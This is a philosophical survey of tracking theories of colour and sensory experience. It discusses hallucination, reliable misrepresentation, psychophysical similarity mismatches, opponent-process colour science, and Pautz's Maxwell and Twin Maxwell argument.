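Philosophers who think Swampman and Twin Harold refute the tracking view hold that anyone who reflects on what an experience is can see that intrinsic duplicates must have the same experiences. John Hawthorne calls the claim "intuitive bedrock", and Terence Horgan and John Tienson call a similar one "self-evident".

Lycan replied that the argument begs the question by assuming that externalism is false. Hawthorne answered that an intuition people have before doing any theory doesn't beg the question merely because it conflicts with a theory, and this seems right. Dretske's main reply was that the best materialist accounts of experience are externalist, which gives us a strong theoretical reason to give up the intuition. He and Tye added the comparison with hearts. Pautz thinks defenders of the intuition could resist all these replies.

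His own case against the intuition appeals to Euclid's visual rays and to two views that philosophers have taken very seriously. According to naive realism, the woman's experience, at least when she sees correctly, consists in her direct acquaintance with the red and round surface of the tomato. A duplicate of her facing something else would have a different experience. The sense-datum theory also allows duplicates to differ in experience, though people usually think of it as a theory about something inner. A sense-datum is separate from the person who is aware of it, even if her brain brings it into existence. If the laws connecting brains with sense-data were partly a matter of chance, two people in the same brain state might be aware of different sense-data, one blue and the other yellow. Philosophers have given many reasons for rejecting these theories, but they have not thought it enough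 to say that duplicates must have the same experience.

H. H. Price thought it self-evident that anyone who seems to see a tomato is aware of an actual red, bulgy patch distinct from himself. If so, a brain that lacked such a patch would lack the experience, whatever its inner state. Since this conflicts with what another philosopher finds self-evident, self-evidence gives little support to either view. Pautz goes further and says that if we went only by what it is like to watch a balloon deflate, we would take the change in our experience to be a change in our relation to the balloon. But his examples are visual, and he allows that a headache may well seem to be an intrinsic property of the person who has it. So the argument from intuition retains more force when we ask whether Swampman could be in pain than when we ask whether he could have visual experiences.

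Opponents of the tracking view need only claim that some creature could have the woman's experience without tracking anything, or could track the same reflectance and see green. This premise is weaker than the claim that every duplicate of her must share her experience. Pautz grants that such creatures seem possible. But several of the philosophers who use the argument, such as Sydney Shoemaker and Brian Loar, are materialists who identify experiences with internal physical or functional states, and it seems just as possible that someone could be in one of those states and see green. Pautz compares a materialist who relies on such intuitions to a person who trusts a weather forecaster about the wind while believing that his wind forecasts are wrong half the time. His reply doesn't prevent non-materialists, such as Chalmers, from using the argument.

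A third intuition, which Pautz calls phenomenal localism, bears directly on the choice between covariation and function. It is the intuition that what a person experiences during a period depends only on the state of the whole universe during that period. Naive realists and sense-datum theorists can accept this, but Dretske can't. If the universe had come into existence ten seconds ago, exactly as it is now, nothing in the woman looking at her tomato would have an evolved function, so on his view she would experience nothing. And if the past had been different in such a way that S had acquired the function of tracking green, the tomato would look green to her now, although nothing in the present would be different.

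Pautz agrees that this is hard to believe and thinks critics should have concentrated on it, but he doesn't regard it as decisive. We also had local intuitions about causation and thoughts about water, and Hume and Putnam have persuaded many people to give them up. And we may be inferring too much from the fact that we don't need to investigate the past to know what we are experiencing. Pautz's three-year-old daughter can tell at a glance that something is a heart, though on Millikan's view being a heart depends on ancestry that she knows nothing about. A tracking theorist who is not persuaded could look for a relation that involves only the present, but Pautz expects that one would be hard to find.

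He concludes that the evidence has to come from neuroscience and psychophysics. For that purpose, it matters little which definition of tracking is correct. Pautz's 2006 argument concerns what he calls wide physical relations, such as optimal covariation and biological function. Neurobiological duplicates living under the same laws can bear these relations to different things. The argument does not depend on cases like Swampman, in which a duplicate forms by chance.

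## Hallucination and the experience of properties that nothing has

During her fever, the woman is aware of red and of roundness, although the table in front of her is bare. This looks like a problem for the view that awareness is a causal relation. Redness can affect her brain only through a red thing, and there isn't one in the room. The fever causes her brain state instead.

Tracking theorists reply that tracking links a property to a type of brain state, not to a single occurrence of it. The fever puts her in S, the type of state associated with the tomato's red. S is still the state that red things would cause in good conditions, or that has the function of indicating red, so it tracks red even when something else causes it. And because S can still guide her beliefs and reaching, she has an experience of red.

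The reply also covers scenes that have never existed. As Bourget and Mendelovici point out, a tracking theorist can say that simple representations get their content from tracking and that complex ones get theirs from their parts. If the woman hallucinates a tomato with blue stripes, her states for red, blue, roundness and stripes need only each track something. The same explanation may work for the Penrose triangle, a drawing in which each corner looks like a possible solid but the whole could not exist.

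The reply requires each simple property to be instantiated somewhere. On Dretske's view, something in the environment of the subject's ancestors must have had it. On Tye's 2000 definition, it need only be the kind of property that would cause the state in optimal conditions. Some experiences seem to present properties that meet neither requirement.

### Shades that nobody has met

David Hume asked whether a man who had seen every shade of blue except one could supply the missing shade in his own mind. If he is the only one who hasn't seen it, an evolutionary theory of representation can explain how he could experience it, since his ancestors may have seen it often. It is harder to explain how anyone could experience a shade that no human had seen before.

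People have probably had experiences of properties that their states did not evolve to indicate. There is evidence that a substance made in recent years has a blue that doesn't occur in nature. The first people to see it can't have been in a state with the evolved function of indicating that blue. Our distant ancestors never smelled petrol either. Some people carry genes for two types of red cone and can tell apart colours that look the same to the rest of us, and it is doubtful that natural selection favoured their additional states for indicating those colours. Experimenters have apparently made people hear sounds of up to 100 kHz by vibrating the bones around the ear, although human hearing normally stops at about 20 kHz.

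Tye's earlier definition handles the new blue better, because it depends only on what would cause the state in good conditions. But if good conditions are the ones the eye evolved to work in, they may not include the new substance. Tye gave up this advantage when he adopted a historical theory in 2012.

A historical theorist can still appeal to the system a state belongs to. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, explains how this works in Millikan's theory. A beaver's tail splash signals danger at that place and time, even if no beaver has ever splashed there before, because selection favoured a general correspondence between where splashes occur and where danger is. Similarly, a bee's dance could indicate nectar in a direction where no hive has ever had any. Colour states might form such a system, so that an unused state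 represents the reflectance that its position in the system assigns to it.

This is a good answer if colour states correspond to reflectances in such an orderly way, which critics of the tracking view deny. Another answer is that the brain state tracks only a broad range, such as blue, while its internal structure determines the shade within that range. That would explain the missing shade, but tracking alone would no longer fix the character of the experience.

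### Colours that no surface can have

If you stare at a bright green patch and then look at a red wall, the wall may look a purer red than any surface looks to rested eyes. Staring at the green fatigues some of your cones more than others. Because the sensitivities of the cones overlap, no light could produce the same balance of signals in a rested eye. So no surface has, or ever had, a red that would cause this experience in optimal conditions.

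A tracking theorist could extend the scale of represented values beyond those that actually occur. A speedometer may be marked up to 160 although the car can't go faster than 120. If a fault pushes the pointer to 150, the speedometer misrepresents the car as going at 150. On Tye's theory, the after-image might likewise represent a degree of reddishness that no actual surface reaches.

Reddish greens and bluish yellows would need a different treatment. In some experiments, people reported seeing these colours when they looked at images held still on the retina. In the simplified version of Tye's theory, a surface is reddish if it reflects more long-wavelength than medium-wavelength light, and presumably greenish if it reflects more medium than long, so no surface can be both. If the reports are accurate, the tracking theorist can say that two states, each of which tracks something possible,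 have combined to represent something impossible.

However, this makes it harder to explain why other impossible experiences don't occur. Pautz (2016), in *Experiences Are Representations*, notes that nobody could have an experience as of something both spherical and cubical, or both pure blue and greenish blue. He considers the explanation that impossible states of affairs cause nothing, so no brain state can track them. But if contents can combine to represent a reddish green, a tracking theorist can't rely on this explanation and has to say why a spherical cube is different.

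Pautz also rejects the explanation for other reasons. A visual system could track the shape of a thing's surface without tracking its colour or background, but it seems impossible to have a visual experience of shape alone, without even black, white or grey. He thinks every theory of experience, including his own, has trouble explaining such limits, so he doesn't treat this as a special problem for tracking theories.

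### Being wrong in the same way every time

Extending a scale helps only if some of the states on it track something they represent. Suppose nothing has ever been coloured in the way things look coloured. All our colour experiences would then be mistaken, but in an orderly way, with ripe tomatoes looking red today and red again tomorrow. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) calls this reliable misrepresentation and argues that tracking theories can't properly allow for it.

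She compares reliable misrepresentation to a test that gives consistent results but measures the wrong thing. A college admissions test might give the same student about the same score each time because it measures hours of preparation rather than aptitude. In her 2016 paper, she says that a representation R of a property P reliably misrepresents for an organism if the organism is wrong whenever it uses R to ascribe P to something, and these ascriptions reliably occur in the presence of some type of state of affairs. Red experiences would then represent redness but track a reflectance.

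Such errors could be very useful. You can find your car by looking for something red, provided that it looks red every time. If sugary things always taste sweet and many poisons always taste bitter, it doesn't matter for survival whether anything really has sweetness or bitterness as we taste them. Mendelovici calls a case "clean" if it has the features we would expect of a reliable state: it is useful, it persists across generations, and a strong causal connection lies behind it. She argues that each of the main tracking theories excludes clean cases:

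- If a state represents whatever accompanies it when it helps its owner, then red experiences represent reflectances, because those are what is there when you find the car. The experiences turn out to be correct.
- If a state represents what accompanied it when it helped the owner's ancestors, the error is possible only if the world has changed. Our ancestors would have lived among coloured things that later lost their colours. Even then the error wouldn't last, because natural selection would soon give the state the function of indicating reflectances.
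- On Fodor's theory, reflectances would have to cause the experience only because redness does. But if nothing is red, our own world is one in which redness doesn't cause it and reflectances still do. Fodor allows for causal laws about properties that nothing has, but such a law would have to be stronger than the actual connection between reflectances and the experience.

The disjunction problem is easier to solve because it concerns occasional mistakes. When the white ball under the red lamp looks red, a tracking theorist can attribute the error to the lamp. In a clear case of reliable misrepresentation, no such explanation is available, because the system is wrong even though it otherwise works exactly as it should.

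Excluding clean cases counts against a theory only if such cases are possible. Mendelovici thinks they may be actual, and offers the feeling of weight as a possible example. We can recognise a dictionary in a dark room by how heavy it feels, but we may also wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. Both would make sense if heaviness feels like a property of the dictionary itself, while we track a relation between the dictionary and the Earth.

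She also thinks that tracking theories make it too easy to prove that things are coloured:

1. I have experiences of redness.
2. Some of them occur in conditions in which such experiences are useful, and were useful to my ancestors.
3. According to the tracking theory, if 1 and 2 are true, then some things are or were red.

It follows, without anyone having to examine any objects, that some things are or were red. Mendelovici objects that a theory of how minds represent things shouldn't settle what the world outside them contains.

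In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga (2013) defends teleosemantics, the family of theories, including Millikan's, that explain representation by biological function. He accepts that these theories exclude stable cases of reliable misrepresentation but denies that this is a fault. If a state represents whatever explains why selection favoured the system producing it, then of course nothing could explain the selection without being represented. Any property that explains the selection must also have had instances at some time. He adds that discovering which property a red experience represents, and in which conditions it was useful, takes a great deal of science, so the proof is harder than it looks.

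In reply, Mendelovici describes a theory on which I imagine something if and only if it is true. On that theory, "if I imagine it, it is true" amounts to "if it is true, it is true", which nobody would deny, but this doesn't make the original claim any more believable. She also denies that we need science to support the premises, because I can tell by introspection that I represent redness, and even someone who distrusts introspection can look at what I infer, say and do.

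Artiga also replies that if science found that colour experiences track nothing at all, he would conclude that they are not representations. Mendelovici answers that if our colour concepts also get their content from tracking, we then couldn't even think that nothing is coloured. Artiga's conclusion is even less attractive for Dretske or Tye, who hold that the character of an experience is a matter of what it represents, because they would have to say that there is nothing it is like to see red.

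Tracking theorists' best reply is that red experiences do represent reflectances, so there is no error to explain. Mendelovici's argument doesn't refute this, and she says that we have to look at the evidence in each case. But she is right that tracking theorists can't dismiss evidence about content just because it doesn't come from their own theory. They rely on such evidence when they deny that a thought about horses is about horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights. If the evidence favoured the view that red experiences represent a redness that nothing has ever had, they would have to give up the theory or restrict it to worlds without clean cases. If they restricted it, tracking a property would not be enough for representing it, and it would be unclear in what sense they had explained representation.

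### Whether anyone can be aware of an absent property

These replies all depend on the claim that the feverish woman can be aware of redness when nothing before her is red. Philosophers use the word "universal" for a property that many things can share, and they call a universal "uninstantiated" if nothing has it. Dretske and Tye accept that people who hallucinate are aware of uninstantiated universals.

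Johnston (2004) developed the idea in detail in *The Obscure Object of Hallucination*. He holds that a visual experience presents a complex of sensible qualities and relations, which he calls a sensible profile. A woman who sees a tomato is aware of particular things that have the qualities in the profile. In a hallucination, according to a passage quoted in the notes *Johnston on hallucination and direct realism*, the visual system presents complexes that nothing in the scene before the eyes instantiates. This helps to explain why a hallucination can introduce her to a new quality, perhaps a red purer than any she has seen, but not to a new object, such as a particular tomato she could wonder about afterwards.

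Some philosophers find it hard to understand how awareness of a universal could be like seeing a red expanse, since the universal redness is not itself red or on the table. *Hallucination Without Sensible Qualities* (2025) defends what it calls the Null View, on which hallucinations that match perception in their immediate causes present no objects and no sensible qualities, although we can't tell them apart from perception. If that is right, the woman was never aware of red in her fever, and representationalists can't explain why her experience is like seeing a tomato by saying that both experiences present the same properties.

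The difficulty also affects Tye's argument from transparency. Pautz, who published *Intentionalism and perceptual presence* in 2007, rejects this argument. One of his doubts concerns hallucination, in which nothing has the qualities we find when we attend to our experience. In 2014 Tye agreed that nobody can attend to what isn't there, but held that an uninstantiated quality *is* there in a hallucination. He said he was puzzled that other philosophers found this hard to understand. For him, to be aware of red is simply to have an experience of a type that tracks red in normal conditions.

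This makes the awareness less mysterious, since the woman doesn't have to inspect an abstract object, but it helps the argument from transparency less. When she attends to her hallucination, she seems to find red on the surface of a tomato. She doesn't find an uninstantiated universal or the fact that her brain state has a certain function, and she would need a theory to learn that either is involved.

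In *Awareness of Properties*, Crane suggests that Johnston goes wrong by treating awareness as a relation. He proposes instead that hallucinations represent properties, and says that if awareness is not a relation, we can be aware of objects in hallucination too. This resembles Lycan's view that a hallucinated tomato is an object of the experience in the way that Santa Claus is the object of a child's belief.

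Other ways of avoiding uninstantiated properties have familiar problems. Adverbialists say that the woman senses "redly" and "roundly", without being aware of any properties. Frank Jackson objected that this view can't distinguish hallucinating a red circle and a blue square from hallucinating a blue circle and a red square, since in both cases the person would sense redly, roundly, bluely and squarely. Sense-datum theorists say that the woman is aware of an inner object that really is red and round. Pautz objects that they have trouble with indeterminate experiences and with experiences of impossible scenes. For example, a sense-datum of a Penrose triangle would apparently have to be an impossible object.

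Primitivists such as Pautz need uninstantiated properties even more than tracking theorists do. When someone has an ordinary hallucination of a tomato on a table, the tracking theorist can say that the red they experience is a property of other things, such as real tomatoes. David Armstrong, who held that every universal has an instance at some time, could accept this. But on Pautz's view, nothing has ever had the primitive red that we experience, so even someone looking at a real tomato in good light is aware of a universal with no instances. He has to reject Armstrong's principle to account for everyday perception, while a tracking theorist has to consider rejecting it only for cases like the after-image.

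On the other hand, the missing shade, the after-image and reliable misrepresentation don't threaten Pautz's view the way they threaten tracking. He thinks the brain state determines which colour a person is aware of, whether or not anything has ever had that colour. His account of colour is an example of reliable misrepresentation, in which we tell reflectances apart by seeing colours that aren't there. A primitivist who thinks tomatoes really have primitive colours can keep Armstrong's principle for ordinary red, but must still explain what we are aware of when we see a red that no surface can have.

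## Similarities among experiences that the tracked properties do not share

Pautz's claim that the brain helps determine which colours we see rests mostly on evidence about similarity. Suppose the woman puts some purple grapes, a blue ball and a green leaf next to her tomato. The blue of the ball looks more like the purple of the grapes than like the green of the leaf. On the tracking view, this similarity must come from the properties that her experiences track. But Pautz compares typical reflectances of such objects and argues that, by any natural measure, the ball's reflectance is no closer to the grapes' than to the leaf's and, if anything, is closer to the leaf's.

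A similarity space arranges things so that the distance between any two represents how different they are. We can draw one space for a set of experiences, another for the physical properties they track, and a third for the brain states that accompany them. Two spaces have a structural mismatch if their distances don't match, for example if blue is closer to purple than to green in one but closer to green in the other. A mismatch can also involve proportions, as when one pain is twice as intense as another but its cause is not twice as strong.

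Nobody can measure the distance between two experiences directly, so psychologists rely on what people say and do. In magnitude estimation, people assign numbers to what they feel, so that a pain three times as intense gets a number three times as high. In sorting tasks, they group the things that seem most alike or rate the similarity of each pair. In hue cancellation, they add light of one hue to light of the opposite hue until neither hue is visible. The more red light it takes to remove the green from a light, the greener that light was. These methods all depend on judgement, so a tracking theorist could attribute a mismatch to people's judgements rather than to the experiences themselves. That is hard to believe in the case of the ball and the grapes, whose similarity seems as obvious as their colours.

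### Pain and sound

The psychologist S. S. Stevens found that magnitude estimates often follow a power law, ψ = kIⁿ, where ψ is the perceived intensity, I is the strength of the stimulus, and k and n are constants. If n is 1, doubling the stimulus doubles the perceived intensity. For an electric current through the fingers, the exponent usually quoted from his work is 3.5. Doubling the current then multiplies the perceived intensity by 2³·⁵, or about 11, and increasing the current by 22 per cent doubles the perceived intensity.

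Pautz contrasts this with the relation between pain and the brain. He cites 1999 work by Robert Coghill and colleagues for the claim that pain intensity is linearly correlated with firing rates in many cortical areas. Coghill's team used positron emission tomography, which measures blood flow, so the claim about firing rates is partly an inference. If that claim is right, the signal is already proportional to the pain when it reaches those areas, so the steep growth takes place somewhere between the skin and the cortex.

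A tracking theorist can answer that pain tracks a disturbance in the body, not the current in an electrode, and that the disturbance may grow much faster than the current. The shock experiments don't rule this out. But Pautz also claims more generally that the extent or intensity of a bodily disturbance is a very poor guide to how much it hurts. Paper cuts make this plausible, since they do little damage but can hurt a lot.

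The tracking theorist could also choose a different scale. If the sensation grows as the current to the power of 3.5, then it is proportional to a physical quantity, the current raised to that power. This removes the mismatch, but only human pain gives us a reason to measure currents this way.

Loudness grows more slowly than sound intensity. According to Pautz, a simple tone sounds twice as loud when its intensity increases tenfold. Loudness is therefore proportional to intensity raised to a power of about 0.3, so doubling the intensity makes the tone only about 23 per cent louder. Loudness also depends on frequency in a complicated way, but standard models give it a simple relation to the total neural activity that the sound produces.

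Speech provides another kind of mismatch between experiences and the properties they track. If experimenters steadily lengthen the delay between the opening of a speaker's lips and the vibration of the vocal folds, listeners hear "da" until the delay reaches about 30 milliseconds, then suddenly hear "ta". The brain's response also changes abruptly at that point, even though the sound changes steadily throughout.

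### Smell and taste

In Pautz's main example from smell, citral and R-limonene both smell of citrus and R-carvone smells of mint, yet R-limonene is chemically more like R-carvone than like citral. He cites a 2009 brain-imaging study in which James Howard and colleagues recorded patterns of activity in the posterior piriform cortex, a region that processes smell. The more alike people rated two odours, the more alike the patterns were. The pattern for R-limonene was closer to the one for citral than to the one for R-carvone.

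For taste, Pautz relies on evidence that similarities among experiences match similarities in patterns of activity across many nerve fibres. Like the evidence from pain, the imaging and nerve-fibre results support his view because the neural response predicts the experience well, while the physical properties of the stimulus predict it badly.

However, the nose may track something other than a molecule's overall structure. Smell receptors respond to only some features of a molecule, so a tracking theorist could identify a smell with a power to stimulate our receptors in certain proportions. Citral and R-limonene might have similar powers. A molecule would have this power even if nobody ever smelled it. But a chemist would have no reason to single out this power without first studying human noses, and the theorist would still have to show that such powers are as similar as the smells are.

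### Why orange looks mixed and red does not

Colours have a structure beyond their similarities to one another, because most hues are binary, meaning that they look like mixtures of two unitary hues. With a little practice, people can say how much of each unitary hue they see in a colour, and they largely agree. In Pautz's example, they might describe a certain purple as 60 per cent reddish and 40 per cent bluish. They don't normally see a reddish green or a yellowish blue.

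The opponent-process theory explains this structure with two neural channels. The eye has three types of cone, most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. *Color realism and color science* (Byrne and Hilbert 2003) describes a simplified version of the theory in which one channel computes L − M and the other computes (L + M) − S, where L, M and S are the outputs of the three cone types. The first channel makes an experience reddish when its activity is above a resting level and greenish when it is below. The second makes an experience yellowish above its resting level and bluish below.

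If the red-green channel is at +0.6 and the yellow-blue channel is at −0.4, the theory predicts the purple just described. A unitary hue occurs when one channel is active and the other is at rest. Each of the two channels can move in two directions, so there are exactly four unitary hues. Light at 500 nanometres, for example, looks pure green because it leaves the yellow-blue channel at rest. Reddish green doesn't normally occur because a channel can't be above and below its resting level at once.

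Philosophers such as C. L. Hardin have used this structure against the view that colours are reflectances. If orange is a type of reflectance, some purely physical feature of that type should make it a mixture of red and yellow. Hardin argued that nothing outside the nervous system has the right structure.

### How well the opponent theory has survived

Pautz concedes that the simple theory has problems. In a relay station between the eyes and the visual cortex, physiologists have found two systems of neurons that add and subtract cone signals, but their activity doesn't match the curves from hue-cancellation experiments. In the cortex, opponent neurons don't seem to fall into distinct classes. Colour scientists have proposed models with more stages to deal with these problems.

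The theory has lost support since Pautz wrote. By 2023, some vision scientists had rejected its two main claims: that we can describe any colour fully by how reddish or greenish, bluish or yellowish, and blackish or whitish it looks, and that three innate brain mechanisms encode these dimensions. They suggest instead that colour categories develop to suit what we need to do with colours.

Two lines of evidence that once supported the theory have also come into question. Pautz cited after-images, which he explained as a channel rebounding past its resting level. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, tested this kind of explanation by measuring the exact colours people see. In one experiment, 52 people each looked at a coloured disc for 30 seconds and then chose the closest match to its after-image from nine comparison colours. In another, ten people adjusted a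 disc to match the after-images of 72 colours. The after-images closely followed a model in which the cones themselves become less sensitive, and were not opposite to the original colours in the way that opponent theories predict.

*Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* reports that artificial networks with different internal architectures produced the same hue-cancellation curves. If so, we can't infer the sensitivities of the brain's colour mechanisms directly from these curves.

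Other findings are more favourable. *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex combine signals* describes circuits at the first cortical stage of vision that combine cone signals by the rules studies of colour perception had predicted. *From pictures to reality* notes that the colour spaces that best model human colour experience are based wholly or partly on the opponent model. But *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* finds no consensus about where and how the brain encodes hue. *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina* reports that researchers still disagree about how many channels determine colour appearance.

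The unitary hues may not be special. According to *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, they are no more salient than other colours and vary considerably between people and between language groups. If they are not special, Hardin's objection is much weaker, because reflectances would not have to reproduce a division between pure and mixed hues.

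This would not undermine Pautz's argument, since he uses the opponent theory only as an illustration. The ball would still look more like the grapes than like the leaf. In his later work, Pautz's main evidence from colour science is brain imaging by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger, who found that similar colours evoke similar patterns of activity in the visual area V4. When arranged by similarity, these patterns form a circle like the hue circle. This evidence doesn't depend on there being two channels or four special hues.

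### From mismatch to the falsity of the tracking view

With the details of the neuroscience set aside, the argument from mismatch runs as follows:

1. The woman's experience of blue resembles her experience of purple more than her experience of green.
2. If the tracking view is true, similarities among her colour experiences derive entirely from similarities among the properties they track.
3. Those properties are types of reflectance, and the type she tracks when she sees blue doesn't resemble the purple type more than the green type.
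4. So the tracking view is false.

A few philosophers resist the second premise. Byrne and Hilbert mention Mohan Matthen, who was willing to concede that physical colours lack the similarities we see but denied that this was a decisive objection. The concession may suit someone who is only defending the reality of colour. It would be a much bigger problem for Dretske and Tye, because they say that the tracked properties determine what colour experiences are like, and what the experiences are like includes how similar they are to each other.

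Most of the debate is about the third premise. Pautz compares the reflectance of one ball with those of one bunch of grapes and one leaf, but on the tracking view blue, like red, is a type that includes many reflectances. Byrne and Hilbert note that some of these can be very different. Two typical reflectance curves can therefore look different even if their types have something important in common.

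Three curves are also a small sample. A statistical analysis of the light reflected by 370 Munsell chips, standard colour samples, found one axis running roughly from red to blue-green and another from green-yellow to purple. The analysts oriented the axes to make them easiest to interpret in terms of perceived colour, so the result doesn't show that the space of reflectances matches the space of perceived colours. It does suggest that reflectances are more orderly than the three curves imply.

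### Proportions of hue

The most developed reply to the third premise uses hue-magnitudes. Tye and Peter Bradley worked out a version on which orange is a conjunction of two hue-magnitudes. But a surface either has both properties or it doesn't, so the conjunction alone doesn't explain how one purple can be more reddish than another.

Byrne and Hilbert add proportions to what experience represents. They start from a puzzle: we say that one sample has more blue in it than another, but an object either has a property or lacks it, so it can't have more or less of one. To solve this, they propose that experience represents magnitudes. A magnitude is a family of properties together with a scale that fixes the ratios between them, whatever unit we use. Length, for example, includes the properties of being two inches long and being six inches long.

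On their account, visual experience represents how much of an object's total hue belongs to each of four magnitudes, R, Y, G and B. When the woman looks at a slightly yellowish tomato, her experience might represent it as having 80 per cent R and 20 per cent Y. A blue ball looks more like purple grapes than like a green leaf because her experience represents both the ball and the grapes as having a lot of B. Green is unitary because an object can look 100 per cent G, while orange is not, because anything that looks orange must look partly R and partly Y.

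The magnitudes must also be physical. As a simplification, Byrne and Hilbert consider the light an object would reflect under light with equal energy at every wavelength. L, M and S are now the degrees to which the reflected light would stimulate the three types of cone. As in the simplified version of Tye's account, the condition for R is L > M and the condition for Y is L + M > S. Reversing these inequalities gives the conditions for G and B. The greater the difference, the more of the magnitude the object has.

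Suppose that for one of the grapes L is 10, M is 7 and S is 19. If we take the differences as the values, R is 10 − 7 = 3 and B is 19 − (10 + 7) = 2. The total hue is 5, of which R makes up 60 per cent and B 40 per cent. These proportions are a physical property of the grape, and they match the proportions someone would report on seeing Pautz's purple.

The cones appear in this definition, but that doesn't make colour depend on anyone's experience. Byrne and Hilbert point out that rubies would still have reflected light as they do if humans had never evolved. The resulting types of reflectance are real properties, though Byrne and Hilbert accept that a physicist would find them uninteresting.

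This is a strong answer to Hardin, who doubted that any physical structure could correspond to the unitary and binary hues. However, the formulas need adjustment. In a colour space built from cone signals, pure yellow lies at an oblique angle to the yellow-blue axis, towards the L − M side. On the simplified formula, a surface that looks pure yellow would therefore seem to count as slightly reddish. Byrne and Hilbert could give the three cone types different weights, and they say that their proposal doesn't depend on the opponent theory. But they would then have to choose the weights to fit what people report, as with the exponent for electric shocks.

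If colours are whatever reflectance-types our visual system tracks, we should expect to need facts about the visual system to find them. But on the tracking view, the physical properties are supposed to explain the similarities among our experiences. That explanation looks weaker if the only reason for measuring reflectances in a certain way is that it reproduces those similarities. Pautz describes the tracked properties as highly unnatural. The extension to other senses is also largely undeveloped, since Byrne and Hilbert's account is about hue, and a similar account of smell would have to deal with many more types of receptor.

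### Colours with similarities of their own

Another way to treat colours as objective properties of objects is to deny that they are identical to reflectances. On this view, the ball is blue because of its reflectance, but its blueness is a further property. Blue could then be more like purple than like green even if the corresponding reflectances are not similar in that way. Keith Allen defends a view of this kind, and it suits naive realists.

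Pautz replies that the links between physical properties and sensible ones would then be wildly irregular. Citral and R-limonene would give rise to similar smells despite being chemically dissimilar, and changing a speech sound by a millisecond would turn an objective "da" into an objective "ta", for no reason to do with listeners. If sensible qualities depend at least partly on neural responses, the links are much more regular, because similarities among the responses match similarities among the qualities.

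Bill Brewer answered that we accept irregular links elsewhere. For example, a beautiful painting may be physically more like an ugly one than like another beautiful one. Pautz thinks such cases become regular once we count our emotional responses among the things that make a painting beautiful. He adds that even if irregular links exist, we should prefer a theory that needs fewer of them. His first reply won't persuade someone who thinks beauty is independent of us, but the second doesn't depend on the first.

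### What a match with the brain shows

Pautz (2014), in *The real trouble with phenomenal externalism*, argued that experience depends on the brain. Hilbert and Klein (2014), in *No problem*, responded by trying to undermine the motivation for some of his criticisms. They defended the tracking view without believing it, though they find it plausible that experience represents things in the external world. They thought Pautz's objections raised questions about perception that matter whether or not the tracking view is true. As their position illustrates, one can accept Byrne and Hilbert's account of what colour experience represents without accepting that tracking explains how it does so.

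Pautz (2014) replied in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism* that externalists and their critics had both missed the best argument against externalism, which is that it conflicts with decades of research in psychophysics and neuroscience.

Pautz relies on the findings both that the structure of our experiences often fails to match the structure of the properties they track and that it matches the structure of the brain states much better. That research would not help him if it showed only that experiences vary with brain states, since what the brain tracks normally varies with those states too.

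The second finding may also have an innocent explanation. Brewer suggested that if smells have objective similarities, we should expect to have evolved similar brain states for detecting similar smells. Pautz answers that similarities among brain states depend on the physical stimulus, the receptors and the later wiring, and that there is no reason to expect any of these to match the similarities among objective smells that are not just chemical properties.

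This answer works well against a naive realist but less well against Byrne and Hilbert. Their hue-magnitudes are ordinary physical quantities, and a device that tracks a quantity in a graded way will usually be in similar states when the values are similar. The column in a mercury thermometer stands at nearly the same height at 20 and 21 degrees. If V4 tracks hue-magnitudes in this way, we should expect its patterns to form a circle like the circle of hues.

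The neural similarity space researchers find may also depend on which brain region they scan and how they compare the scans. A match in V4 shows that V4 contains information about how alike colours look, but not that its activity makes them look that way.

So the tracking theorist can reply to the existing colour evidence if our visual system tracks hue-magnitudes. Pautz grants that it does for the sake of argument, because he thinks the problem is how the tracking view explains our awareness of the magnitudes. The wiring beyond our cones might have evolved so that a surface with both R and Y put people into the state that goes with pure red. That state would still have tracked R and Y together.

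## Maxwell and Twin Maxwell: same property tracked, different experience

In Pautz's 2006 thought experiment, Maxwell, an ordinary human, looks at an orange square in daylight. His counterpart, Twin Maxwell, looks at a square with the same reflectance in a nearby possible world that differs from ours in a few accidents of evolution. The two men have identical cones, so the light affects their eyes in the same way. But the wiring that compares the cone signals evolved differently in Twin Maxwell's species. Maxwell therefore enters a binary state, in which his red-green and yellow-blue channels are both active, while Twin Maxwell enters a unitary state, in which his red-green channel is active and his yellow-blue channel is at rest.

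Pautz thinks evolution could easily have gone this way. Natural selection may have favoured wiring that makes fruit and leaves produce very different states, but many kinds of wiring would do that equally well, and chance decided among them. He doesn't specify Twin Maxwell's wiring, but it is easy to invent an example. Suppose that Maxwell's channels compute L − M and (L + M) − S, as in the simplified opponent theory, while Twin Maxwell's compute 2L − S and 2M − S. Four surfaces would then have these effects, with the red-green channel first:

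| Surface (L, M, S) | Maxwell's channels | Twin Maxwell's channels |
|---|---|---|
| The square (10, 6, 12) | +4, +4 | +8, 0 |
| A similar surface (10, 6, 11) | +4, +5 | +9, +1 |
| A surface that looks pure red to Maxwell (10, 6, 16) | +4, 0 | +4, −4 |
| A leaf (6, 10, 12) | −4, +4 | 0, +8 |

Each man's brain responds very differently to the square than to the leaf. The square puts the two men into different states, but those states have the same causes. A surface makes Maxwell's channels equally positive exactly when S is twice M and L is greater than M. Exactly the same surfaces excite Twin Maxwell's red-green channel and leave his yellow-blue channel at rest.

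The men behave slightly differently. The square and the second surface put Maxwell in very similar mixed states, so he readily groups them. Only the second surface puts Twin Maxwell in a mixed state, so Pautz infers that he would be less inclined to group them. If asked whether there was any yellow in the square, Maxwell would presumably say yes and Twin Maxwell no.

The argument against the tracking view is then short:

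1. Maxwell and Twin Maxwell have different experiences of the square.
2. Every version of the tracking view implies that they have the same experience, because they track the same property.
3. So every version of the tracking view is false.

### Why their experiences should differ

Pautz supports premise 1 mainly by appealing to internal dependence. He argues that in actual people the activity of the opponent channels, or of whatever replaces them in a better theory, directly determines whether a colour experience is mixed. Twin Maxwell's world is so close to ours that the same should hold there. Even a dualist who thinks that basic laws connect brain states with experiences should agree, because those laws would presumably still have held if humans had evolved different wiring, just as the law of gravitation would still have held if they had evolved to be heavier. So Maxwell sees orange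 and Twin Maxwell sees pure red.

This reasoning doesn't require phenomenal internalism. Even someone who thinks experience depends partly on the surroundings should expect Maxwell and Twin Maxwell to have different experiences, because their brains differ while the relevant surroundings are the same. Internal dependence only has to cover brain differences large enough to affect later processing and behaviour, not every small one.

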